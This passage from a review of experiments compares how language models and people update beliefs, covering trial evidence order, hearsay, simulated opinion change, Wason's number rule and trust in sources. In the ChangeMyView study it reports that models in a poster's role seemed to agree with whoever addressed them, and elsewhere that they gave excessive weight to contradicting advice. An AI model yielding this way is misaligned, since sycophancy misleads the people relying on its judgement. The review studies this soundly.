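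Vitali and Banaji consider another defence, that the judge might suspect Person X of prejudice. They reply that the same model had just relied on sex in its own estimates. This is true of its first estimates about the pilot. But its revised estimates were 95% or higher in about three quarters of GPT-4o's responses and nine tenths of Claude's, so those estimates could differ little between men and women. The consistency defence doesn't fully explain the harsh judgements, because a person can be wrong about nurses without being unintelligent, and Claude gave the lowest mark for intelligence 96% of the time. The models were harsher than people, but a different belief about nurses may have produced some of that harshness.

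### Failing to withdraw a conclusion

In the hospital task, a model has to strengthen or weaken a belief by degrees, but people often have to abandon an everyday conclusion entirely. Someone who hears that Pip is a bird can reasonably conclude that Pip flies, until they learn that Pip is a penguin. For *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) built a program that generates conversations of this kind, with invented words in place of "bird" and "penguin" so that a model can't answer from memory. Each turn adds one fact, and the model has to judge whether the conclusion now holds. The program works out the correct answer from the rules.

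To measure confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues looked at turns where the model had just answered "yes". They subtracted its accuracy when the next fact defeated the conclusion from its accuracy when the next fact supported it. They tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended thinking, on problems with chains of default rules and problems with categories that inherit properties from larger categories. This difference in accuracy was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and problem type. On default rules, it ranged from about zero to 0.94. The largest difference was for GPT-5.1, which gave up its conclusion on 3.5% of the turns where it should have.

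"Confirmation bias" may be too specific a name for this. The right answer is still "yes" after a supporting fact but changes after a defeating one, so a model that just repeated its last answer would always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second. It would show the largest possible gap in accuracy without weighing any evidence. A stricter test would compare supporting and opposing facts that both call for a change of answer. Sadhu and colleagues also didn't test people, so the gaps don't show whether models hold on to conclusions more than people do.

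The models often recognised that a fact weakened a conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. After each new fact about default rules, they also had to say whether it strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95% of the defeating facts as weakening, but it withdrew the conclusion only 20% of the time. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85% and 15%. A person who did this would seem stubborn, but the models' answers again depended on the order of the questions. When the question about strengthening or weakening came first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy on it fell from 97% to 26%. Apparently the models' ability to judge what a fact implied depended on having just answered the main question, even when that answer was wrong.

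Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules from 0.67 to 0.01 and its gap on category problems from 0.30 to 0.07. This is a good comparison because the model was otherwise the same. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and it had a gap of 0.67 on default rules and none on categories. In Kraishan's management scenarios, models that reasoned were no less biased. Those scenarios had no answer that a model could derive step by step, whereas Sadhu and colleagues' problems do, so reasoning had more opportunity to help.

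### Stubborn and easily swayed

Models can also give up an answer too easily. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in the same experiment. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message then gave advice that the researchers had chosen but attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The researchers left the first answer visible in some versions and replaced it with "xx" in others.

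Kumaran and colleagues mostly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. It never switched when the first answer was visible and the advice either agreed with it or was missing. The visible answer added no new information about the city. Some of the switching with the answer hidden was random, because a model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, but showing the answer clearly made the model less likely to change it. Psychologists call a similar effect in people choice-supportive bias.

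Kumaran and colleagues could read Gemma's initial confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers, then remove its answer from the conversation and ask again. This let them separate the effect of having been confident from the effect of seeing its earlier answer. No experiment on people can separate the two this way, because people remember both the choice and the confidence they stated.

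Kumaran and colleagues also compared each change in confidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The odds for B fall from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, so the model's confidence should drop to 63% and it should keep its answer. If the adviser says B instead, its confidence should rise to 90%. The two pieces of advice have equal weight, 3.7 decibans, in opposite directions. The models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them. The researchers also report both effects for GPT-4o and o1-preview, which are now old models too.

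This seems to contradict Sadhu and colleagues' finding that models ignore opposing evidence, possibly because the adviser names a rival answer that the model only has to accept, while a defeating fact requires the model to work out the new answer itself. The misleading cues that Gupta and colleagues tested also named a wrong option. No one has yet tested both kinds of evidence on the same models, so differences between the models could explain the results instead. Either way, a model may react very differently to being asked "are you sure?" than to being given a relevant fact.

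### Strong evidence first, and hearsay

In a trial, the order of the evidence is part of each side's strategy. Cheng and colleagues turned criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into a persuasion game for six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Another model divided the transcripts into pieces of evidence and rated their strength, and people's ratings largely agreed with the model's. The six models read the evidence over three rounds and decided after each round whether to convict. The most incriminating evidence came first in the prosecution's order and last in the defence's. Under both orders, a model had read the same evidence by its third decision.

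Without instructions about how to update, the models became more willing to convict as the evidence got stronger. In trials where the pieces of evidence were roughly independent, the larger models' probabilities of guilt correlated moderately with those from Bayes' rule, while the smaller models' probabilities were more scattered. But all six models convicted more often when the evidence was presented in the prosecution's order, even when they were instructed to follow Bayes' rule.

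Most of that difference may be reasonable. With the Bayesian prompt, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials after the first round of the prosecution's order and in 22% after the first round of the defence's. It had read different evidence at that point, so its answers should have differed. Only a gap that remains after the third round violates Bayes' rule. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models violate it and favour early evidence, as people do in motivated reasoning. They cite a sharp fall in convictions when weak evidence followed strong, but convictions should have changed little if the models were favouring early evidence.

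The prompt could also change how much the models changed their beliefs. In the first round of the prosecution's order, DeepSeek-V3.1 convicted in 56% of trials when told to use Bayes' rule, 7% when told to stay closer to a reference belief, and 88% when told to give the evidence too much weight. The smallest model often couldn't distinguish between the rules.

A much smaller change of wording also makes a difference. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models a short scene and a hypothesis about it, then added a sentence that people had labelled as strengthening or weakening the hypothesis. The sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The models gave the hypothesis a probability with and without the added sentence, in separate conversations, so neither answer could influence the other. Jhang tested 15 model configurations, several of them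 recent, on 120 to 240 scenes.

All 15 moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them hearsay produced a significantly smaller movement than the plain statement did:

| Model | Average movement, plain statement | Reduction for hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 points | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 |
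| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 (not significant) |

An ideal reasoner would also move less for hearsay. Suppose a fact holds in 80% of cases if the hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. A stranger might mention it 90% of the time when it holds and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The stranger's report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9, so the weight of the evidence falls from 6.0 decibans to 2.7. But as long as the stranger is more likely to say true things than false ones, a report should never push a belief the other way. The models moved the wrong way slightly more often after hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

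The discount for hearsay also depended on whether the sentence was strengthening or weakening. OLMo-2 raised its probability by 14.4 points for a plain strengthening sentence and 4.7 for the same sentence as hearsay, but it treated weakening sentences almost identically in both forms. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay reduced the effect of a weakening sentence from 24.7 points to 16.5 and barely changed the effect of a strengthening one. A general rule about trusting strangers less wouldn't produce either pattern, although Jhang noticed the patterns only after seeing the data and did not test them separately.

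The people who labeled these scenes gave only the direction in which a belief should move, so the correct size of the movement is unknown, and Jhang does not claim that models react too much or too little. The size of the movement also depended on how Jhang asked for the estimate. When OLMo-2 had to list five estimates with weights instead of giving one number, its average movement fell from 20.0 points to 6.3, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell only from 25.3 to 22.8. Results from the five-estimate format alone could therefore suggest that OLMo-2 is far more conservative than GPT-6.1 Sol, although the two are fairly close when they give single estimates.

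In all of these experiments, someone else chose the evidence. A person trying buttons to learn what they do, or an AI agent interpreting biological data, also has to decide what to examine.

### Predicting a particular person

Comparisons with Bayes' rule can show that people and models err in the same direction, but not that a model would change its mind when a given person would. Two studies from 2026 tested this more directly by asking models to role-play real people. Such experiments measure how well a model predicts human belief change, and the model may revise its own answers differently.

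For *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) recruited 391 people in the UK. Participants gave their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then read three Reddit comments on each topic and gave their views again. Six models each simulated every participant. Each model received the person's age and other demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and first opinion, along with the same comments, and predicted the person's second opinion.

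Pohl and colleagues measured error in two ways. For each person, they subtracted the model's answer from the human answer, then averaged these differences, so errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They also averaged the sizes of the errors.

| Model | Average difference | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
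| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

GPT-5-Mini came closest to the human average but was second worst at predicting individuals, missing by about four fifths of a step on the scale. This can happen because errors about individuals can cancel out in the average. For example, if one person moves up a step after reading the comments and another moves down a step, a model that predicts the reverse gets the average exactly right but misses both people by two steps. Only Llama's average differed from the human average by a statistically significant amount after correction for testing six models, so a researcher who looked only at averages would have concluded that the other five simulated people well.

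The models also differed from people in ways the average doesn't show. They changed opinion more often but by smaller amounts. A single conservatism parameter can't explain this, because giving all evidence too little weight would make shifts smaller but not more frequent. Pohl and colleagues suggest that models may tend to take an action when the prompt mentions it as an option, but didn't test this. Most of the models also predicted too many neutral opinions and too few strong ones.

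People often kept their opinion, and a rule that repeated each person's first answer would predict all of those cases exactly. A simulator that can't beat this rule hasn't learned much about persuasion. The models also showed little ability to predict which comments would persuade which people. Participants ranked the three comments by how convincing they were, and the correlation between each person's ranking and that of the model simulating them was close to zero for all six models. People disagreed a lot about the comments, which limits how well anyone could predict their rankings, but the models gave much the same rankings whichever person they were simulating.

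*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses cases in which people changed their minds outside an experiment. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite objections, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models, in the role of the person who wrote the post, read the post with one reply at a time and decided whether the reply had changed their view.

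The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from .079 for GPT-4o-mini to .178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half of the replies had earned a delta, a kappa of .178 means that GPT-5.5 was right about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The real posters changed their views in response to 50% of replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reported a change for about 80%, and GPT-5.5 also leaned towards accepting replies, while GLM-4.7 reported a change for only about 33%. MiniMax-M2.5 matched the posters' 50% rate but was wrong about 43.5% of individual replies, so it was poor at identifying which ones had persuaded them. It gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 59% of replies.

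These leanings depended heavily on the role the models were given. When Chen and colleagues asked them to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, all eight became too sceptical. In the poster's role, Gemini had wrongly accepted 38% of all replies and wrongly rejected 8%. As an observer, it had almost exactly the reverse error rates, so the first result alone doesn't show that Gemini is credulous. Chen and colleagues suspect that models in the poster's role were agreeing with whoever was addressing them.

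Models and posters also responded differently to some features of the replies, though long replies and links to outside material worked better on both. Replies whose vocabulary differed from the original post's were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade the models. Perhaps people value a consideration they hadn't thought of, whereas the models are more easily persuaded by a reply that stays close to the question. Replies that relied on emotion alone persuaded 42% of posters and 24% of models on average, but they made up only about 1% of the replies.

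The best comparison for the models' 59% accuracy would be with other people reading the same posts and replies. If they were also right about 59% of the time, the low score would reflect how hard strangers are to predict. The models knew nothing about a poster beyond the post, and posters surely differ in how open they are to argument. The labels are also imperfect, because a reply without a delta may have persuaded someone later in the discussion. The models agreed with one another more than with the posters. Even the two models that agreed least had a kappa of .190, higher than any model's agreement with the posters. This suggests that the models share a way of judging arguments, but other people might also agree with one another more than with the poster.

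Telling the models a person's age, education and personality scores made no consistent difference to Pohl and colleagues' simulations. The person's first opinion mattered far more. When the models had to guess this as well, their guesses were too moderate, and the final opinions of all six models then also differed significantly from people's. This is a serious problem for simulated social networks in which models debate over many rounds, because each round starts from the opinions produced in the last, so errors can build up.

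Cheng and colleagues tried telling models how a person updates beliefs instead of who the person is. They fitted Grether's formula to the verdicts from each of 446 sessions of the Old Bailey, covering 56,623 cases, and gave the resulting values of α and β to the models as instructions. With these instructions, the stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5% to 9% better than when they were asked to play a judge with a particular background. Some improvement is unsurprising, since the values came from the court's own verdicts.

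## Experiments on choosing what evidence to look for

Someone who chooses their own evidence can go wrong by looking in the wrong place or by misreading what they find. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, designed a game that measures these two errors separately. A player sees four buttons, A to D, and each press shows either red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. Up to three buttons are unavailable in any round. After 2 to 15 rounds, the player has to say which button is mostly red. Only this final answer scores points, so the only reason to press a button is to gather evidence.

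Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the mostly red one, or odds of 1 to 3. The mostly red button is 1.8 times as likely as any other to show red (90% ÷ 50%), so a red on button A raises A's odds to 1.8 to 3, or 37.5%. The mostly red button is a fifth as likely as any other to show green (10% ÷ 50%), so a green would lower A to 6.25%. A green is therefore stronger evidence than a red, at 7.0 decibans against A compared with 2.6 in its favour.

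The colour should also affect which button the player presses next. Suppose one press remains and all four buttons are available. After a red on A, pressing A again raises the chance of a correct final answer from 37.5% to 44% on average. Pressing B wouldn't raise it, because even a red there would only bring B level with A. After a green on A, pressing A again doesn't help, but trying a different button raises the chance from 31% to 44%. Even a perfect player would win at most 44% of games with two presses, so losing a short game isn't necessarily a sign of poor reasoning.

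### Separating the search from the conclusion

To measure the two errors, Guiomar and colleagues kept each player's presses but used Bayes' rule to choose the final answer. Suppose a player wins 60% of games but would have won 65% by applying Bayes' rule to the same evidence. The five-point difference is the player's inference loss. The researchers also used a learning algorithm to train a reference player to press well, and chose its answers by Bayes' rule too. If the reference player wins 72%, the seven-point difference between 65% and 72% is the first player's sampling loss. Nobody has worked out the best way to press when buttons disappear at random, so the reference player is probably only close to ideal.

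Fifty people played in person, and 46 of them finished 100 games each. They won about 61% of their games on average, with a range of 37% to 77%. GPT-5 mini, the best of the models, did about as well as the average person. The top quarter of people did about seven points better. The other models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three of these models date from 2025, and newer versions have since replaced them.

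Longer written reasoning improved the models' scores, and nearly all of the improvement came from drawing better conclusions from the evidence. The best reasoning models did this as well as people, and some did better. The models' choice of buttons improved only slightly. At best, they chose nearly as well as the lower three quarters of people, and the most skilled people still chose much better. Models that reasoned little or not at all did about as well in long games as in short ones, which suggests that they hardly used the extra evidence.

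Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a simulated player to the choices that people and models made. It has four adjustable variables:

| Variable | What it measures | Effect of longer reasoning on most models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Whether early or late presses count for more | Closer to equal weight |
| Strategy | How closely choices follow the evidence | Much closer for final answers, but presses still followed it less than people's did |
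| Choice bias | A preference for certain letters, whatever the evidence | Weaker |
| Occlusion awareness | How reliably the player avoids unavailable buttons | Better |

The memory variable sets how much the stored evidence shrinks or grows in each round before the new result is added. If it shrinks by 20% each time, a result from five rounds ago keeps about a third of its weight, and the simulated player is forgetful. The player is stubborn if the stored evidence grows, because early results then dominate. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b was stubborn and Gemini 2.5 Flash was forgetful. In one game the evidence first favoured button C and later button A, and gpt-oss-20b stayed with C. More reasoning brought both models closer to weighing all rounds equally.

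People drew fairly good conclusions in the button game, so a model that became more accurate also became more like them. In tasks where people usually make mistakes, greater accuracy would make a model less like them. The button game result therefore need not conflict with the finding by Binz and colleagues that reasoning models predict people's responses slightly less well than base models do.

The comparison of button presses was not entirely fair. The screen prevented people from pressing an unavailable button, whereas a model could choose one and presumably waste the round. Some of the models' sampling loss may therefore come from choosing unavailable buttons rather than from poor judgement about where to look. But the models' prompt gave the number of rounds, which should have helped them plan. Guiomar and colleagues tested only one version of the game, with the same number of buttons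 and the same percentages throughout.

### The number rule

The player of the button game knows the four possible answers from the start, but in most investigations people have to think of the possible answers themselves. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. They could write down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule when they felt highly confident that they knew it. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

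Many students first thought of a narrower rule, such as numbers going up in twos. They tried sets like 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18, heard "yes" each time, and announced the wrong rule. Only six students were right on their first announcement, while 22 were wrong and one never announced a rule.

Wason compared the sets that each student tried with the reasons they had written down. For every set that agreed with a stated reason, the six successful students tried an average of 1.79 that conflicted with one, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong. The successful students also tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, while the others tried fewer than four. Because the unsuccessful students both stopped early and looked mainly for agreement, the experiment can't show how much each habit contributed to their errors.

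Ten students found the rule at their second attempt, after Wason told them the first was wrong. Others reworded their rule and thought it was a new one. One 19-year-old announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next rule was that adding the difference between the first two numbers to the second gives the third, which describes the same sets of numbers. She gave up after 45 minutes. Wason compared this rewording to magical thinking, in which people believe a spell failed only because someone mispronounced it.

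### Models and the number rule

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of this task to eleven models, counting three Qwen3 models twice because they ran both with and without thinking. Each game started with a set of numbers that fitted four different rules. For example, −1, −81, −91 are all negative, all end in 1, are in descending order, and have the smallest number last. On each of 45 turns, the model stated its best guess at the hidden rule and then proposed a set to test.

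With the ordinary instructions, the models found the rule in anywhere from 6% of games (Qwen3-8B without thinking) to 73% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). One of the remedies described below raised Gemini's score to 78%. All eleven models tested more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that didn't. GPT-4o found the rule in nine of 80 games, each time with its first guess, before it had tested anything.

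Thinking helped the Qwen3 models find the rule, although they proposed fewer disconfirming tests:

| Model | Success without thinking | Disconfirming tests per confirming test | Success with thinking | Disconfirming tests per confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |

For Qwen3-32B, disconfirming tests fell from one in three to about one in eight. As in the button game, reasoning seems to have improved the models' conclusions more than their search for evidence. But the ratio may overstate how often the models that didn't think were trying to disconfirm their guesses. Jhaveri and colleagues used a program to check each test against the model's stated guess, so a test counted as disconfirming even if the model had misapplied its own rule. Such mistakes seem likely without thinking,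 because the Qwen3 models then wrote only about seven or eight tokens a turn.

Across all the thinking models, those that made more disconfirming tests tended to succeed more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest ratio, 0.66, and the highest success rate. But a stronger model could be better at both, so this correlation doesn't show that the tests caused the success.

These ratios are also hard to compare with Wason's. He checked each of a student's reasons against all the sets that came later, while Jhaveri and colleagues checked each set only against the latest guess. Wason's students could stop whenever they liked and learned when an announcement was wrong, whereas the models had to continue for 45 turns and never heard whether a guess was right. Both groups favoured confirming tests, but we can't tell from the ratios which group did so more.

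### When a confirming test is a good test

Trying cases that ought to fit a guess is not always a mistake. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) call this a positive test and point out that it can prove a guess wrong, because the answer may be "no". A negative test tries a case that the guess rules out. Which of them can expose a mistake depends on how the guess differs from the real rule. Suppose the guess is "numbers going up in twos":

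| Real rule | Positive test | Negative test |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | 6, 8, 10 gets "yes", as every positive test will | 2, 4, 7 gets "yes" and exposes the mistake |
| Three even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and exposes the mistake | 4, 6, 2 gets "yes" and exposes the mistake |
| Consecutive even numbers | 1, 3, 5 gets "no" and exposes the mistake | 2, 4, 7 gets "no", as every negative test will |

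Wason's task is the case in the top row. Klayman and Ha note that he designed it that way to show the danger of looking only for confirmation. Someone who began with too broad a guess and made only negative tests would be just as unable to discover that the guess was wrong.

Positive tests are often the better choice when what you are looking for is rare. Suppose 10 of a town's 100 restaurants have contaminated water, and an inspector has a list of 10 suspects, only five of which are correct. Testing a restaurant on the list has a 50% chance of showing that the list is wrong, while testing one of the other 90 has about a 6% chance. But if 50 restaurants are contaminated, including all 10 suspects, testing a suspect will never show that the list is wrong, while testing one of the others has a 44% chance of doing so.

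Navarro and Perfors (2011) showed in *Hypothesis Generation, Sparse Categories, and the Positive Test Strategy* that positive testing is close to the best strategy when each possible rule covers less than half of all cases. They also argue that useful categories tend to be narrow because their members must resemble one another. Even Wason's rule, "increasing numbers", is narrow in this sense, since it covers only about a sixth of all sets of three. Positive testing can still fail on a rule chosen to defeat it, even if it works well across many possible rules.

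Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, go further and defend people who prefer sources close to their own views. They imagine someone choosing a newspaper to find out whether energy prices will rise, and calculate which source would make a wrong conclusion least likely. Someone with no prior leaning should choose a neutral source, and the best choice moves towards a person's own view as they become more confident. Someone who is nearly certain should choose a source that would always agree with them if they were right, because a single disagreement would then prove them wrong. In Wason's task, a "yes" to 8, 10, 12 can't expose a wrong guess in this way, because Wason would have said "yes" whether or not the guess was right. The calculation uses mathematics from quantum theory, for sources whose answers have no joint probability distribution, so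 it doesn't apply directly to experiments with buttons or number rules, where ordinary probability is enough.

Jhaveri and colleagues accept Klayman and Ha's point but say that the rules in their own study were generally broad. Some were fairly narrow, however, such as "all end in 1" and "all cube numbers", and positive tests can expose a wrong guess about those. To address the objection, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) built the games in *FALSIFYBENCH* so that the first guess would usually be too narrow. For example, the model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule is "animals". It then states a guess, proposes three more items, and learns whether they fit the rule. The researchers checked the design by having GPT-5-Mini compare every guess with the hidden rule. For eleven of the twelve models, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns, and in those turns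 only a negative test could have exposed the mistake.

Success in these 100 games ranged from 12% for GPT-5-Nano to 75% for GPT-5.2-Chat. Models that relied more on positive tests succeeded less often. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, but 66% to 82% of the tests run by models tuned only to follow instructions, which solved 33% to 41% of the games. The stronger reasoning models looked for disconfirming evidence more often here, whereas the Qwen3 models did not do so more often when they switched to thinking. But the models in these games differ in much more than whether they reason, so the Qwen3 results are better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

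Negative tests alone were not enough, because a test can show that a guess is wrong without suggesting a better one. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about spelling, such as that all the items begin with the same letter. These guesses may have misled it, or it may have tried them only after running out of better ideas.

People may have the same difficulty. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) compares people with a simulated player in Zendo, a game about finding a hidden rule through experiments. The simulated player considers a limited set of possible rules and chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one that should reduce its uncertainty most on average. Beyond some point, giving it more computing power made it less like people. This fits the idea that people choose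 sensible tests for the possibilities they have thought of, but think of too few. For example, someone who has only thought of rules that involve going up in twos may not see why 2, 4, 7 is worth trying.

### Remedies from psychology

Psychologists have found ways to help people with Wason's task, and Jhaveri and colleagues tried two of them on models. In Dual-Goal, the player has to find two rules, one for the sets that fit the hidden rule, called DAX, and one for all the others, called MED. In Think-in-Opposites, the player picks a feature of an example and tests a set with the opposite feature. After seeing 12, −36, −36, a player might notice that the last two numbers are equal and try a set in which they differ.

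Dual-Goal can work without making people more eager to prove themselves wrong. Klayman and Ha describe a 1980 experiment in which people given the DAX and MED labels solved the task much more often, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual. The participants treated MED as a separate rule and made positive tests of both rules. Any set they tried as an example of MED was one their DAX rule excluded, so they found the disconfirming cases without looking for them.

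The remedies had very different effects on models with and without thinking. These are the average success rates:

| Group | Ordinary instructions | Dual-Goal | Think-in-Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking | 42% | 57% | 55% |
| Five models without thinking | 19% | 13% | 25% |

The main result Jhaveri and colleagues report, a rise from 42% to 56%, averages the two remedies and covers only the thinking models. When models answered without thinking, Dual-Goal made the average worse. Keeping track of two rules may be too much for a model that has to answer immediately.

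Some models improved while running a clearly larger share of disconfirming tests. With Think-in-Opposites, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode went from 0.14 disconfirming tests per confirming test to 0.54, and its success rate rose from 41% to 61%. But QwQ-32B improved from 50% to 59% with almost no change in its ratio. The instruction may have helped it choose more useful tests of the same kind or consider a wider range of rules. Many models also wrote longer reasoning with the remedies, which could explain part of their improvement, although QwQ-32B improved with Think-in-Opposites while writing less.

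Because an instruction in the prompt helps only when someone includes it, Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on tests that these models had proposed under Think-in-Opposites, but replaced the special instructions with the ordinary ones. The models then did about as well without the Think-in-Opposites instructions as they had with them on number rules they had not trained on. Qwen3-8B improved most when it was trained on the larger model's tests instead of its own, which nearly tripled its success rate.

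To see whether the habit would carry over, the researchers used the Blicket test, which psychologists invented to study how children learn about causes. Some objects, called blickets, can turn on a machine, and the player places objects on it to work out which are blickets and what rule turns it on. The machine might need at least one blicket, all of them, or exactly one. The trained models did better than the original models, but not as well as the originals did with Think-in-Opposites in the prompt, which had raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 57% to 86% and Qwen3-8B's from 32% to 40%.

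The same training also seemed to help with competition mathematics. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers told it so and let it try again, up to five times. After the training, Qwen3-8B eventually solved 60% of problems from AIME 2025, an American school competition, up from 33%. On a harder set, it solved 40%, up from 30%. Qwen3-32B's gains were smaller and not statistically significant.

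The mathematics result is harder to interpret than the one with blickets. The researchers had already told the model that its answer was wrong, so it had to try another approach rather than look for evidence against the answer. This is closer to the problem of Wason's students who kept rewording the same rule. The transfer tests also didn't include a model trained on the same number of ordinary tests, so the improvement might come from practice at this kind of game rather than from thinking in opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether the training would help an agent do scientific research or find faults in software.

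Developers could also have a program calculate which question to ask. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* describes a shopping assistant that works this way. A language model estimates how likely each answer would be if the customer wanted a particular product, and the system asks the question with the highest expected information gain. It asked more informative questions than the systems it was compared with, and was more likely to find the product the customer wanted. However, a shop already has a list of its products, whereas Wason's students had to think of the right rule before they could test it.

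## Experiments on deciding which sources to trust

Anna and Ruth know about the spot on their father's lung only because a radiologist wrote about it. Evidence that consists of someone else's word is called testimony, and most of what people know about history, science and the news comes from it. Language models depend on it even more. A model can check a proof or run a program, but most of what AI systems encounter is testimony, as Loi (2026) points out in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*.

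Bayes' rule applies to testimony as it does to a medical test. An adviser who is right about yes-or-no questions seven times in eight provides a likelihood ratio of 7, or 8.5 decibans, while one who is right half the time provides no evidence. An adviser's interests matter as well as its accuracy. Suppose an industry lobby would call a nuclear plant safe 90% of the time if it was safe and 80% of the time if it wasn't. The lobby's statement that the plant is safe then provides only half a deciban of evidence that it is. If an anti-nuclear group would call the plant safe 20% of the time if it was and 2% of the time if it wasn't, the same statement from that group provides 10 decibans.

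Psychologists have studied how people decide whom to believe since at least 1951, when Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss showed that comparable messages influence people more when they come from a credible source. Their American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. In 2000, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger found that people judge advisers by their past performance and adjust how much they rely on them. Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) use the term "epistemic vigilance" for checking whether a speaker and a claim deserve belief.

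People's vigilance is far from perfect. Paul Hanel and colleagues found in 2018 that Democrats and Republicans agreed more with uncontroversial aphorisms when they thought a politician from their own party had said them. Hearing a claim twice makes it seem truer, and this effect can outweigh the credibility of its source. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often went along with a group that was plainly wrong about the length of a line.

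### Recognising the better source and following it

A model that ignores a reliable source may not have noticed that the source is reliable, or may have noticed but given that no weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) designed 500 fictional scenarios to separate these failures. In one, a trusted record says which of two cabinets held a binder at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about where it was at noon. The scenario also lists eight earlier reports from each observer. One observer got seven right, and the other got four right. The model has to say which cabinet the evidence better supports as the binder's location at 14:00. In a separate conversation, it has to say which observer had been more accurate in the earlier reports.

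The researchers then swapped the two track records, kept everything else the same and asked again. If a model always chooses the observer with the better record, its choice changes every time, which counts as an effect of 100 percentage points. The effect is zero if the records don't affect its choice. They ran similar comparisons for other features of the evidence, with 48 questions per scenario and 13 models.

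Eight of the models picked out the better observer at least 98% of the time. The effect of the swap on those eight ranged from 0 to 100 points. These are the results for five of them on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Picked out the better observer | Track records swapped | Reports from separate records instead of a shared one | Report about noon instead of 08:00 | Order on the page |
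|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All columns after the first percentage show the change in the model's choices, in percentage points. A negative number in the last column means the model favoured the report that came later on the page.

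GPT-6 Sol always followed the track records, and it almost always chose a report about noon over one about 08:00, which the trusted 10:00 record had made out of date. GPT-5.4 was just as good at identifying which source had been right more often, but this hardly affected its choices. They depended instead on whether two reports came from separate original records or the same one. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to both track records and separate origins, though less strongly in each case than the most responsive model. Paragraph order influenced Qwen3.5-27B's choices, although it has no bearing on where the binder was. Among the other models, Kimi-K2.6 (88.3 points) and Grok 4.3 (73.0) also relied heavily on track records.

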